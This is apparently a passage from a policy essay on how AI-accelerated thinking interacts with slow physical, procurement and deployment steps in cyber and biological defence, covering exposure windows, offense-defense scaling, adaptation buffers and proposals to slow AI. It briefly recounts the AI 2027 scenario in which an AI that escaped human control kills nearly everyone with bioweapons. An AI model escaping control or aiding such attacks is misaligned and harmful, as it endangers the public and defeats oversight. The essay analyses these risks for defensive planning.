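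Before an agency can replace an old program with a rewritten one, it has to establish who owns the new code, whether the existing contract covers it, and who will repair it. If the agency needs a new contract, it must let competing firms bid. The agency's security staff then have to approve the program, and users have to confirm that it still does everything the old one did, including things nobody wrote down.

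Suppose (the numbers are invented) that rewriting takes 12 months by hand and one month with AI, and that contracting and approval take 18. AI then cuts the total from 30 months to 19. Halving the 18 months as well would cut it to 10. AI could provide some of that second reduction by writing tests that compare the old and new programs and by preparing the documents for security approval. The bidding period protects taxpayers from paying whatever the current supplier asks. This protection matters more when rewriting is faster, because an agency that pays the old price for much cheaper work wastes most of the saving.

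The Institute for Progress gives no timings, so its prediction is an educated guess. Purchasing rules can also speed up a defense. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. A supplier that wants these contracts has to finish its post-quantum products by then, whatever its other customers ask for. The June order adds procurement requirements for civilian agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *From Strategy to Implementation*.

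### When rules move quickly

Governments can act much faster than these examples suggest. In June 2026 another executive order set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back 19 days later, according to an October article in Lawfare. Fist and colleagues think early access can help defenders find and patch flaws before attackers have the same models. Thirty days is about enough to find and repair many flaws, but installing the fixes typically takes 87 days.

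This was fast because the president could act without Congress, under existing export-control powers, and because only a handful of companies had to respond. Each could do so by changing who had access to a computer system, without building or installing anything.

The government also skipped the steps that let outsiders check its work. Lawfare's article describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement. Companies therefore can't easily predict what will get a model blocked, and the public can't tell whether the 30 days lead to any repairs. A public comment period might have exposed such problems, but it would have taken several months, during which new models would have come out with no arrangement in place.

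The order on cryptography contains both fast and slow steps. Each agency had 30 days to name a person in charge of the switch, and the White House budget office had 90 days to issue guidance, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. The budget office issued it on June 24, two days after the order, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* by the law firm Wiley. The science office also had 90 days to issue its DNA framework but still had not done so after a year. Officials had presumably drafted the cryptography guidance before the president signed the order, and agencies had been listing their vulnerable systems for several years under earlier rules. Preparation and political attention therefore probably explain the difference better than the length of the deadline.

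NIST published a draft timetable for the switch to new cryptography in November 2024 and the final version on October 27, 2026. Five weeks later, Soghoian reports, it announced that it would soon publish a more aggressive one. NIST can set a new date within weeks, but an earlier date doesn't give organisations more money or staff. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor, whom Otto quotes, expects the switch to be hardest for operators of critical infrastructure that lack the money or staff to move quickly.

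## The attacker has slow steps too

Growth models include no opponent or deadline, but a defender's deadline depends on how fast an attacker works. Attackers also have to plan, build, test and deliver their attacks, so Amdahl's law limits them too.

For the people at risk, what counts is the exposure window, the time they spend unprotected once an attack is possible. If both sides start on the same day,

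exposure = defense time − attack time

A negative result means that the defense is ready first.

### Two races

In the two hypothetical races below, AI makes thinking (analysis, design and planning) ten times faster on both sides. Everything else takes as long as before.

| | Attack | Defense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First race, before AI | 100 days of thinking | 20 thinking + 60 deploying = 80 days | Defense ready 20 days early |
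| First race, with AI | 10 days | 2 + 60 = 62 days | 52 days of exposure |
| Second race, before AI | 30 thinking + 300 in the laboratory = 330 days | 20 thinking + 200 deploying = 220 days | Defense ready 110 days early |
| Second race, with AI | 3 + 300 = 303 days | 2 + 200 = 202 days | Defense ready 101 days early |

The first race resembles a software attack. Someone can prepare the attack entirely at a computer, but the repair still has to reach every machine. The second race resembles a biological attack, where the attacker has to make something physical.

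Both sides get the same tool, so the difference comes from the steps it can't speed up. Let T be a side's thinking time, F its fixed time, and s the speed-up. With D for defense and A for attack,

exposure = (F_D − F_A) + (T_D − T_A)/s

As s grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, and the side with the longer fixed steps finishes last. In the first race the formula gives 60 − 80/s, so the defense loses its lead once thinking is more than 1.33 times faster, a speedup that even a mediocre AI system can provide.

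Giving the defender better AI than the attacker hardly helps in the first race. Even if the defender's thinking took no time, exposure would only fall from 52 days to 50. Cutting deployment from 60 days to 8 would eliminate the exposure.

Assuming that both sides start at the same time favors the defender, because attackers can work in secret. In the second race, the defender can start up to 101 days late and still finish in time. A defender who starts only when the attack is ready leaves people exposed for 202 days.

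### Weakest links and best shots

How much a late or careless defender matters to everyone else depends on the kind of protection. With ordinary public goods, the contributions add up, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two extreme cases in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In the first, each citizen of an imaginary island builds one stretch of the sea wall, and the flood comes in over the lowest stretch. The wall is a weakest-link good because the smallest contribution determines everyone's safety. In the second, several missile batteries around a city fire at a single incoming warhead, and one hit saves everybody. This defense is a best-shot good because only the best contribution counts.

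Defenses fit these types roughly as follows:

| Type | What determines protection | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The worst contribution | Patching every server on a network, screening at every DNA company |
| Sum | The total | Masks, air cleaners, vaccinations |
| Best shot | The best contribution | Designing a vaccine, writing a software repair, finding the flaw in a proposed cipher |

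AI is well suited to best-shot work because one laboratory's excellent result can serve the whole world. It improves a weakest-link defense only if it reaches the least capable participant. Many defensive programmes start with a best-shot step and end with steps of the other two types, so the early work is much easier to speed up than the rest.

Many small chances can combine into a large one, which can help or hurt defenders. If 100 teams each have an independent 1 percent chance of designing a working vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. The chance is also 63 percent that at least one of 100 hospitals on a shared network leaves a way in for an attacker, if each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so.

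Hirshleifer expected people to neglect weakest-link goods less than other public goods, because nobody can rely on a neighbor's high wall to make up for their own low one. But some may be unable to afford a higher wall. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) assumes that many leading technology companies will invest in cyber defense, and focuses on "trailing-edge" organizations. A small water utility may know that it is the weakest link and still have nobody to install updates.

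### Why harm may come before the benefits

Jones argues that weak links may speed up AI's risks even as they delay its benefits, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking just one. His example is an AI system with superhuman programming skills that helps someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The CES function shows the same asymmetry. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, a tenfold increase in one task's output raised the total by only 34 percent, while a tenfold decrease would lower it by 87 percent.

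However, an attack is also a chain of tasks that all have to succeed. If AI does nine of an attacker's ten tasks, the attacker still has to do the tenth, just as a vaccine maker would. Jones's argument is therefore strongest where AI can already do the whole attack, as it increasingly can in hacking. It is weaker where the attacker needs to do laboratory work, unless that work has also become easy.

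### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with such work. In summer 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone, without instruction, on tasks that model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The others had the internet but no AI.

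Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better along the way. More of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and on average they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

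Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others to succeed, but only 5.2 and 6.6 percent did, so the work was much harder for beginners than the specialists had thought. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate tasks, none of which the trial required.

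Some of the participants' difficulties came from bad advice. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but better models could avoid these thinking errors. Other difficulties were practical, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

These results are for models that were over a year old by December 2026. Hong and colleagues mention tools that automate laboratory work and newer biology systems that make fewer errors, and they warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

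The physical barrier therefore seems likely to weaken, though nobody has published a comparable trial that shows by how much. Beginners probably spend a lot of their laboratory time on failed attempts, which good advice can reduce even if cells grow no faster. In the second race, the defense would lose its lead only if the attacker's laboratory time fell from 300 days to under 199.

### How the balance changes with investment

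Political scientists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes as both sides invest more, using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws. In both models, additional investment favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high.

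A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share x of them. The attacker can use any flaw that it has found and the defender hasn't, so the number of usable flaws is 100 × x(1 − x). The last column assumes instead that users install only half of the repairs in time.

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if users install every repair | Usable flaws if they install half |
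|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 50.0 |

At first, two small searches rarely find the same flaws, so attackers gain. As both searches improve, the defender finds nearly everything the attacker finds. But in this version, better searching starts to favor defenders only if users install more than half of the repairs before an attack; otherwise, attackers keep gaining. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed 26 percent of known exploited flaws, which suggests that many are still far from that threshold.

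*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies spend more on defense.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. In its model, attackers can use AI to strengthen their attacks or to weaken the defender's AI. Weakening the defender's AI is worthless if the defender has none, but becomes more valuable as the defender invests. A defender who starts with an advantage can therefore lose it by investing more. Garfinkel and Dafoe's defenders gain because flaws run out, whereas in the newer model the defense becomes a target. Neither result shows which effect is larger in practice.

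Optimists can point out that computing has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't overrun the internet. Sequencing a genome has also become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per person show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, despite guns, tanks and aircraft. One possible explanation is that most attackers also have something to defend, so a technology that favors attack threatens its owners too.

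This record is weaker evidence than it looks. War deaths depend heavily on how long countries are willing to fight. People also avoid putting valuable things where they can't protect them, so low losses online partly reflect what businesses kept offline until encryption was good enough. The long-run average also hides terrible years.

A fixed delay in defenders' response could also upset a balance that had been stable for decades if attackers get faster. If attackers find a new method every 100 days and defenders need 10 days to respond, people are vulnerable 10 percent of the time. If both become ten times faster, the figure stays at 10 percent. But if only attackers become ten times faster, they find a new method every 10 days while defenders still need 10 days to respond, so people are vulnerable all the time.

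### When defenders have the same AI

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, an AI system that has escaped human control kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defenses about the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

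Buterin estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles. The factors multiply only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone, and if the measures are already in place nearly everywhere. Buterin agrees that many of them would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. He also notes that a defense doesn't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter the attacker.

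The discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) is largely about timing. Kokotajlo accepts that defenders could foil any particular attack with careful preparation, but thinks a six-month lead for the hostile AI would probably be too much. The researcher Tom Davidson replies that six months seems manageable, because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people would build the defenses beforehand, since they rarely do.

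Kokotajlo and Davidson could each be right about a different kind of attack. Suppose defenders start six months late on a programme that takes three years at a steady pace. If the attacker needs three years to build robots and factories, the defenders will have finished five-sixths of their work when the attack comes. If the attacker needs only a year to make a pathogen, the defenders will have finished one-sixth. Installing five-sixths of the planned air cleaners would still protect many people, but securing five-sixths of the servers on a computer network might leave it no safer than before.

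Amodei is more pessimistic about biology than about cybersecurity. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he writes that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for large numbers of people. In terms of the earlier formula for equipment, the attacker needs no factory for the last and largest part of production. If infections double every week, they grow from 1,000 to 10 million in about 93 days, and no vaccine plant expands output that fast.

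More capable AI may not make up for this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that even a very good system for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker system. Buterin's filters and lamps avoid the problem because they don't depend on identifying the pathogen. But people have to install them before an attack, without knowing whether they will need them.

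### Adaptation buffers

The adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available, could give defenders a chance to adapt. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, measures this period from when the best models show what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner argues that governments can't permanently stop a given AI capability from spreading. Although training the best model gets more expensive every year, matching last year's best gets cheaper, and a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good home computer within a couple of years. Nuclear weapons are different because they require enriched uranium, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes as a physical bottleneck. Nuclear treaties have been at least partly enforceable because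 they target this slow step, which attackers can't avoid, but enforcing them has still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner would use the buffer for measures such as stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease detection and helping operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that societies should reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread, since restricting their spread gets harder as more developers appear.

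With a buffer, the exposure formula becomes

exposure = defense time − (buffer + attack time)

if defenders start on the buffer's first day. A buffer of eight months, or about 240 days, would let the defense in the first race finish 188 days early. A respirator programme that takes a year would still be 115 days late against an attack that takes ten days to prepare. It would be in time if the attacker needed 300 days in a laboratory as well. How much buffer a country needs therefore depends on the attacker's slow steps as much as its own.

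Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the release of open models that match the frontier, so that the buffer ends later. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that it starts sooner. Forecasting doesn't slow AI down, but somebody has to act on the forecast. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

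### Why slowing AI can help

In the first race, unlimited AI for the defender saves only two days. If attackers instead got the AI 58 days after defenders, both sides would finish at about the same time. The attackers would do 58 days of thinking at the old speed and the remaining 42 days' worth in about four. Delay helps because defenders keep deploying in the meantime, and more AI labor can't replace the days that deployment takes.

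Delay can also do harm. Suppose an attack takes 10 days of thinking and 100 of physical work, while the defense takes 200 and 50. Without AI, people are exposed for 140 days. If AI makes thinking ten times faster on both sides, the defense takes 70 days and the attack 101, so the defense is ready 31 days early. A general slowdown would leave people exposed for longer. Defenders who still need a scientific breakthrough, such as a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, may be in this situation.

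*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of leading AI companies, calls for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. It has 1,386 signatories and says society may need extra time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed in September with a plan to slow development. He thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks if researchers used them to make AI systems safer. He also wants more time for public debate.

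In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. It would let the government block dangerous training or releases, and would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), it also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files anyone would need to copy it.

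Two groups have estimated how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives results from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply the waiting period to every new AI model.

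| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

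Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The figure is small because the company's other research continues during the six weeks. A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects add up. Gould and Bostock explain that even the combined effects are limited, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

A factory already making 5 million respirators a month can make at most half a million more during a delay of 2 or 3 days. During a delay of 126 days it can make about 21 million, more than the 16 million that RAND calculated for vital workers in the United States. Neither delay adds any respirators if nobody has ordered them.

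A slowdown at the frontier also doesn't necessarily lengthen the adaptation buffer. If the best models and the widely available ones both arrive four months later, the time between them stays the same. Programmes already under way, such as the switch to post-quantum cryptography, gain four months, but those that start only once a new capability appears gain nothing. Better security for model weights could do more for these later programmes, because a thief who copied the best model could end the buffer immediately. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make theft much harder, they may help defenders more than the estimate of 2 to 3 days suggests.

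How long a company or country can wait depends on its competitors. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks very low risk would require many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares it to driving slightly slower near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. All three worry most about losing control of AI. Only the longer slowdown Lifland wants would give defenders much more time for protection that takes years to build, such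 as new transformer factories.

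## Shortening, avoiding or starting the slow steps early

Defenders who can't count on a longer slowdown can still add capacity at a slow step, choose a design that avoids it, carry it out before the threat appears, or let AI make a decision that people make now.

### Adding capacity at the bottleneck

Suppose a hypothetical vaccine programme can make the active ingredient for 10 million doses a month, fill 5 million doses and inject 6 million. A second filling line of the same size would raise filling capacity to 10 million, but injections would rise only to 6 million because the country has too few nurses to give more. Four-fifths of the new line would stand idle. A smaller line and more nurses might have protected more people for the same money.

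The US Army could end up with a similar imbalance if its new shell-filling plants open on time while metal parts remain scarce.

The Institute for Progress's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes rewriting 100 million lines of open-source code in the safer language Rust, and predicts that the bottleneck will move twice. AI already translates code so quickly that human review takes longer, so about 70 percent of the plan's $100 million would pay for expert staff. Once they catch up, the delay moves to organizations that keep running old software for fear of disrupting a stable system, a problem that hiring more reviewers would not solve.

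New capacity can also arrive too late, or lose its customers after the emergency, as many of the new respirator makers did in 2021.

### Reusable respirators

A hospital that relies on disposable respirators needs new deliveries throughout a pandemic. A reusable respirator has a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, so one substitutes for hundreds of disposable ones. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) reprints estimates by Baracco and colleagues of the respirators health workers would need per million inhabitants in a severe pandemic.

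| Stockpile | Respirators | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable, used once | 6,112,500 | $512,000–1,001,000 |
| Disposable, used five times | 1,222,500 | $103,000–201,000 |
| Reusable | 10,612 | $74,000–127,000 |

For the whole United States, this comes to about 3.4 million reusable respirators or nearly 2 billion disposable ones.

If workers use each disposable respirator five times, reusable ones are only about a third cheaper, so much of the financial saving disappears. But factories still have to make 115 disposables for every reusable one. In an emergency, when production is the constraint, that difference matters more than the price.

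The estimates cover purchase and storage but leave out cleaning and training. A later hospital study, reported by the trade publication McKnight's, put the price of a reusable respirator at about $20 and a new filter at $10, compared with $3 for a disposable. At those prices, a reusable respirator with one spare filter costs as much as ten disposables.

Reusable respirators shift some of the work from factories to hospitals, which have to fit them, clean them and train staff to use them. At three hospitals in British Columbia, the extra training added 10 to 15 minutes to each fitting session. Hospitals also have little practice with them. In one survey, 94 percent of health care facilities used disposable respirators, while 31 percent used reusable ones, usually for fewer than ten employees. A hospital that starts using them during a pandemic has to train its staff when they have the least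 time, so it would do better to use some in ordinary work beforehand.

### Rewriting software in a memory-safe language

Patching removes flaws one at a time, while rewriting software in a memory-safe language such as Rust rules out most memory flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The Institute for Progress estimates that memory flaws make up around 70 percent of the security flaws in software written in C and C++. The rewritten software still has to reach every user, but it can replace many later patches.

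Google's Android operating system provides the best data. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, estimates 0.2 memory flaws per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in roughly 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. Even if those lines contained a hundred more flaws, Rust's rate would still be about one-fiftieth that of C and C++. Android's memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

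Google achieved this mainly by using Rust for new code and leaving most of the old code alone. The benefit of rewriting old code is less certain, because years of patching may already have removed many of its flaws. The Institute for Progress expects its $100 million plan to save about $2 billion. It assumes that a repair costs $3,000 and that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of flaws, at a cost of $4.8 million each. On those assumptions, the average flaw costs $27,000, so to save $2 billion the plan would have to prevent about 74,000 flaws, or 740 per million lines. That is close to Google's figure for C and C++, but too high for libraries that programmers have already cleaned up.

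AI has made rewriting software much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who works at Anthropic and used its models, estimates that a small team would have needed a year. At that rate, ten such projects running at a time would translate 100 million lines in about seven months.

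GitHub moved over 800,000 lines of its Copilot software to Rust in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). This is good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of better security, because the old language, TypeScript, already prevented most memory flaws. Programs without good tests would take longer. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google's security team used AI to replace giflib, an image library written in C, and found that such translations still need human oversight.

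A rewrite can also introduce new flaws. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has replaced its basic commands with Rust versions. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* says that an outside audit found 113 issues in the new commands and that the developers have since fixed most of them. Funk (2026) notes in *uutils coreutils CVEs* that 44 of the issues received entries in the public catalogue of flaws.

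None of the audit's findings was a memory flaw, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). The developers had made new logic errors, which Rust doesn't catch. In some cases, an attacker could swap a file after a program checked its location but before the program acted on it. Ubuntu therefore kept the old commands for copying, moving and deleting files in its April 2026 release and replaced them in October. The audit delayed part of the switch by six months but kept the new flaws from reaching users.

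### Stockpiles that expire

Defenders can also carry out a slow step before anyone needs the result. In the 2009 flu pandemic, the US national stockpile released more than 85.1 million disposable respirators, according to the National Academies. That is about 4 percent of what Baracco and colleagues estimate health workers would need in a severe pandemic. The government never fully replaced them, and during the shortages of 2020 health officials let staff wear expired respirators.

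Baracco and colleagues assume a shelf life of five years. To maintain a stockpile of nearly 2 billion disposables, the government would have to replace about 33 million a month, more than American factories made in 2019. A stockpile of reusable respirators would need fewer than 700,000 replacements a year.

Hospitals can avoid waste by using their oldest respirators first and buying new ones to replace them, but only if they stock no more than they would normally use before the respirators expire. Fraser Health, a health authority in British Columbia, normally used about 75,000 disposable respirators a year, so it could use at most 375,000 in the five years before they expired. At the peak of the 2009 pandemic it used more than 19,000 a week, so that stock would have lasted about 20 weeks. Any more respirators would have to come from a factory or from a reserve that somebody eventually throws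 away.

### Factories kept ready

Fist and colleagues want Congress to pay for respirator reserves that are available from the first day of a pandemic, and for factories that stay in working order between emergencies. A ready factory reduces the stockpile a country needs, because the stock only has to last until production starts.

Suppose hospitals would use 5 million disposable respirators a month in a pandemic. If new production takes six months to start, they need 30 million in stock. If a standby plant can start within a month, they need only 5 million. Storing and replacing the other 25 million would cost $2 million to $4 million a year, based on cost estimates by Baracco and colleagues. A standby plant that costs less than this to keep ready would save money even if no pandemic came.

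Idle plants can fail when they have to produce. In 2012 the US government contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to keep a vaccine plant in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. In 2021, contamination there ruined enough Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine for about 15 million doses. Regular orders between emergencies give staff practice and reveal such problems earlier, but they make a standby plant more expensive.

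### Approving a vaccine platform in advance

Regulators can do part of their work early if many vaccines share the same technology. Flu vaccine makers already change strains from year to year without repeating the large trials. In December 2022 Congress created a similar route for other medicines. Once the FDA designates a "platform technology", a developer can reuse some of the data from an approved product when applying for a new one.

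The time saved depends on which step the earlier data replace. An instant FDA review would have saved Moderna only 18 days in 2020. Regulators could have removed most of the 126 days between the start of phase 3 and the application if they had relied on immune responses and earlier trials of the same platform, as CEPI proposes for the people at highest risk.

Developers have to pay for those earlier trials without knowing which virus will come. A platform's good record also doesn't guarantee that the next product will be safe. In July 2025 the FDA withdrew the designation from a Sarepta gene-therapy platform after patients died of liver failure. A safety problem in a shared vaccine platform could affect many vaccines at once, so a country would be safer with more than one platform.

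### Letting AI make the decision

Human review would have been the bottleneck in the Bun project, which added over a million lines of code. Sumner instead assigned at least two AI reviewers to each AI agent that wrote code. The reviewers saw only the proposed change and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner watched for recurring mistakes and corrected the process that produced them.

Bun's existing tests provided an independent check on this arrangement. They contain about a million assertions about how the program should behave, and they worked just as well on the Rust version. Without them, the AI reviewers could have approved an error that the AI programmers had missed, since both were copies of the same model.

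Few government decisions can be tested quickly. An official who closes schools or orders ten million air cleaners may not learn for years whether the decision was right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, predicts that good decisions will still depend on the speed of human brains and institutional schedules, even when people have superhuman AI advisers. In its thought experiment, the twentieth century runs ten times faster and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

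Governments can save time and still keep control of a decision by making it in advance. The Institute for Progress suggests that governments could start stockpiling protective equipment, such as respirators, when early versions of new AI models show signs of dangerous biological abilities. Officials would debate the threshold beforehand and place the order as soon as a model crossed it. A false alarm would cost money, though the respirators would remain usable for years.

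Even AI that only gives advice requires preparation. When *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* came out in March 2025, British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models. The paper recommends that governments revise their rules, agree on confidentiality terms with AI companies and start training staff.

### A rule for when to start

Defenders can't afford to do everything at once, and AI will make some of the work much cheaper. The latest safe starting date is

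latest start = danger date − lead time that remains after AI's help

Suppose an attack becomes possible in 36 months. A software rewrite takes 40 months by hand, but 4 months with AI that becomes available in 24 months. A plant takes 30 months to build with or without AI.

| | Software rewrite | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time if work starts now without AI | 40 months | 30 months |
| Lead time with AI, from month 24 | 4 months | 30 months |
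| Latest start | Month 32 | Month 6 |

The rewrite can wait for AI, but work on the plant has to start within six months. If programmers started the rewrite by hand today, they would have 16 months of work left when the AI arrived, and the AI would finish it in 1.6 months. The rewrite would be done in month 25.6 instead of month 28, so two years of labor would bring it forward by only 2.4 months.

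The calculation has to include every remaining step. If contracting and approval take 18 months after the rewrite, the new software goes into use in month 46, ten months too late. Programmers can still wait for AI, but only if the government cuts contracting and approval to eight months by the time the rewrite is finished.

The Institute for Progress advised governments to fix slow procurement immediately, before formal verification became affordable. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and it was too expensive to apply to all critical infrastructure when the Institute wrote. The Institute expected better AI to make it affordable quite suddenly, and advised governments to track AI's abilities so that they would know when to act.

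Suitable tools for rewriting software may already exist. If AI can translate half a million lines of code in 11 days, a plan that allows two years for such tools to appear is out of date, at least for programs with good tests.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same distinction more generally. It argues that there is little point in searching for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon do it far faster, because the early work matters only until the AI arrives. Other work can't wait, because some dangers will come before AI can help with them and some opportunities will close, such as the chance to shape international norms on autonomous weapons while countries are still setting them. Treaties, new institutions and human training also take years, and better AI may not speed them up much.

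People can also make the useful AI arrive sooner. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests collecting specialized data, defining tests of good performance and removing obstacles to adoption. It argues that even a gain of a few months could let a protective capability arrive before the danger it addresses. In the example, AI that arrived in month 20 would finish the rewrite by month 24.

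### When the danger date is uncertain

Nobody knows when the attack will become possible, so a defense timed for the average date can easily be late. If the attack is equally likely to become possible at any time between months 26 and 46, the average is still month 36, but a defense finished that month has a 50% chance of being late.

| Choice | Ready in month | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
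| Start the rewrite by hand now, finish with AI | 25.6 | 100% |
| Start the rewrite when AI arrives | 28 | 90% |
| Start the rewrite in month 32 | 36 | 50% |
| Start the plant now | 30 | 80% |
| Start the plant in month 6 | 36 | 50% |

If the builders start on the "latest" date, the plant now has only an even chance of being ready in time. Each month of delay lowers its chance by 5 percentage points, so they should start at once.

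For the rewrite, gaining only 2.4 months raises the chance of success from 90 to 100 percent. Suppose the whole rewrite costs $100 million by hand and $10 million with AI. Starting by hand now costs $60 million for the first two years and $4 million to finish with AI, which is $54 million more than waiting. The extra 10 points are worth $54 million if a late rewrite would cause more than $540 million in damage. Waiting is better for a minor program, but it may not be for software that runs a national power grid.

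The AI's arrival date is uncertain too. If the danger arrives in month 36, the AI must be available by month 32 for waiting to work. A government that waits should therefore decide beforehand when it will stop waiting and hire programmers.

### Building the wrong thing

An early start can also commit defenders to the wrong design, as an early HAWK standard would have done. A plant built for one type of vaccine may be of little use if the next pandemic needs another.

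Builders can reduce this risk by postponing the choices that depend most on the threat. Suppose the first 12 of the plant's 30 months go to land, a power connection and a building that could hold several kinds of machine. If work starts now, the builders can wait until month 18 to choose the machines and still finish by month 36. A flexible building costs more, and waiting that long uses up the six months that would have protected against an early attack.

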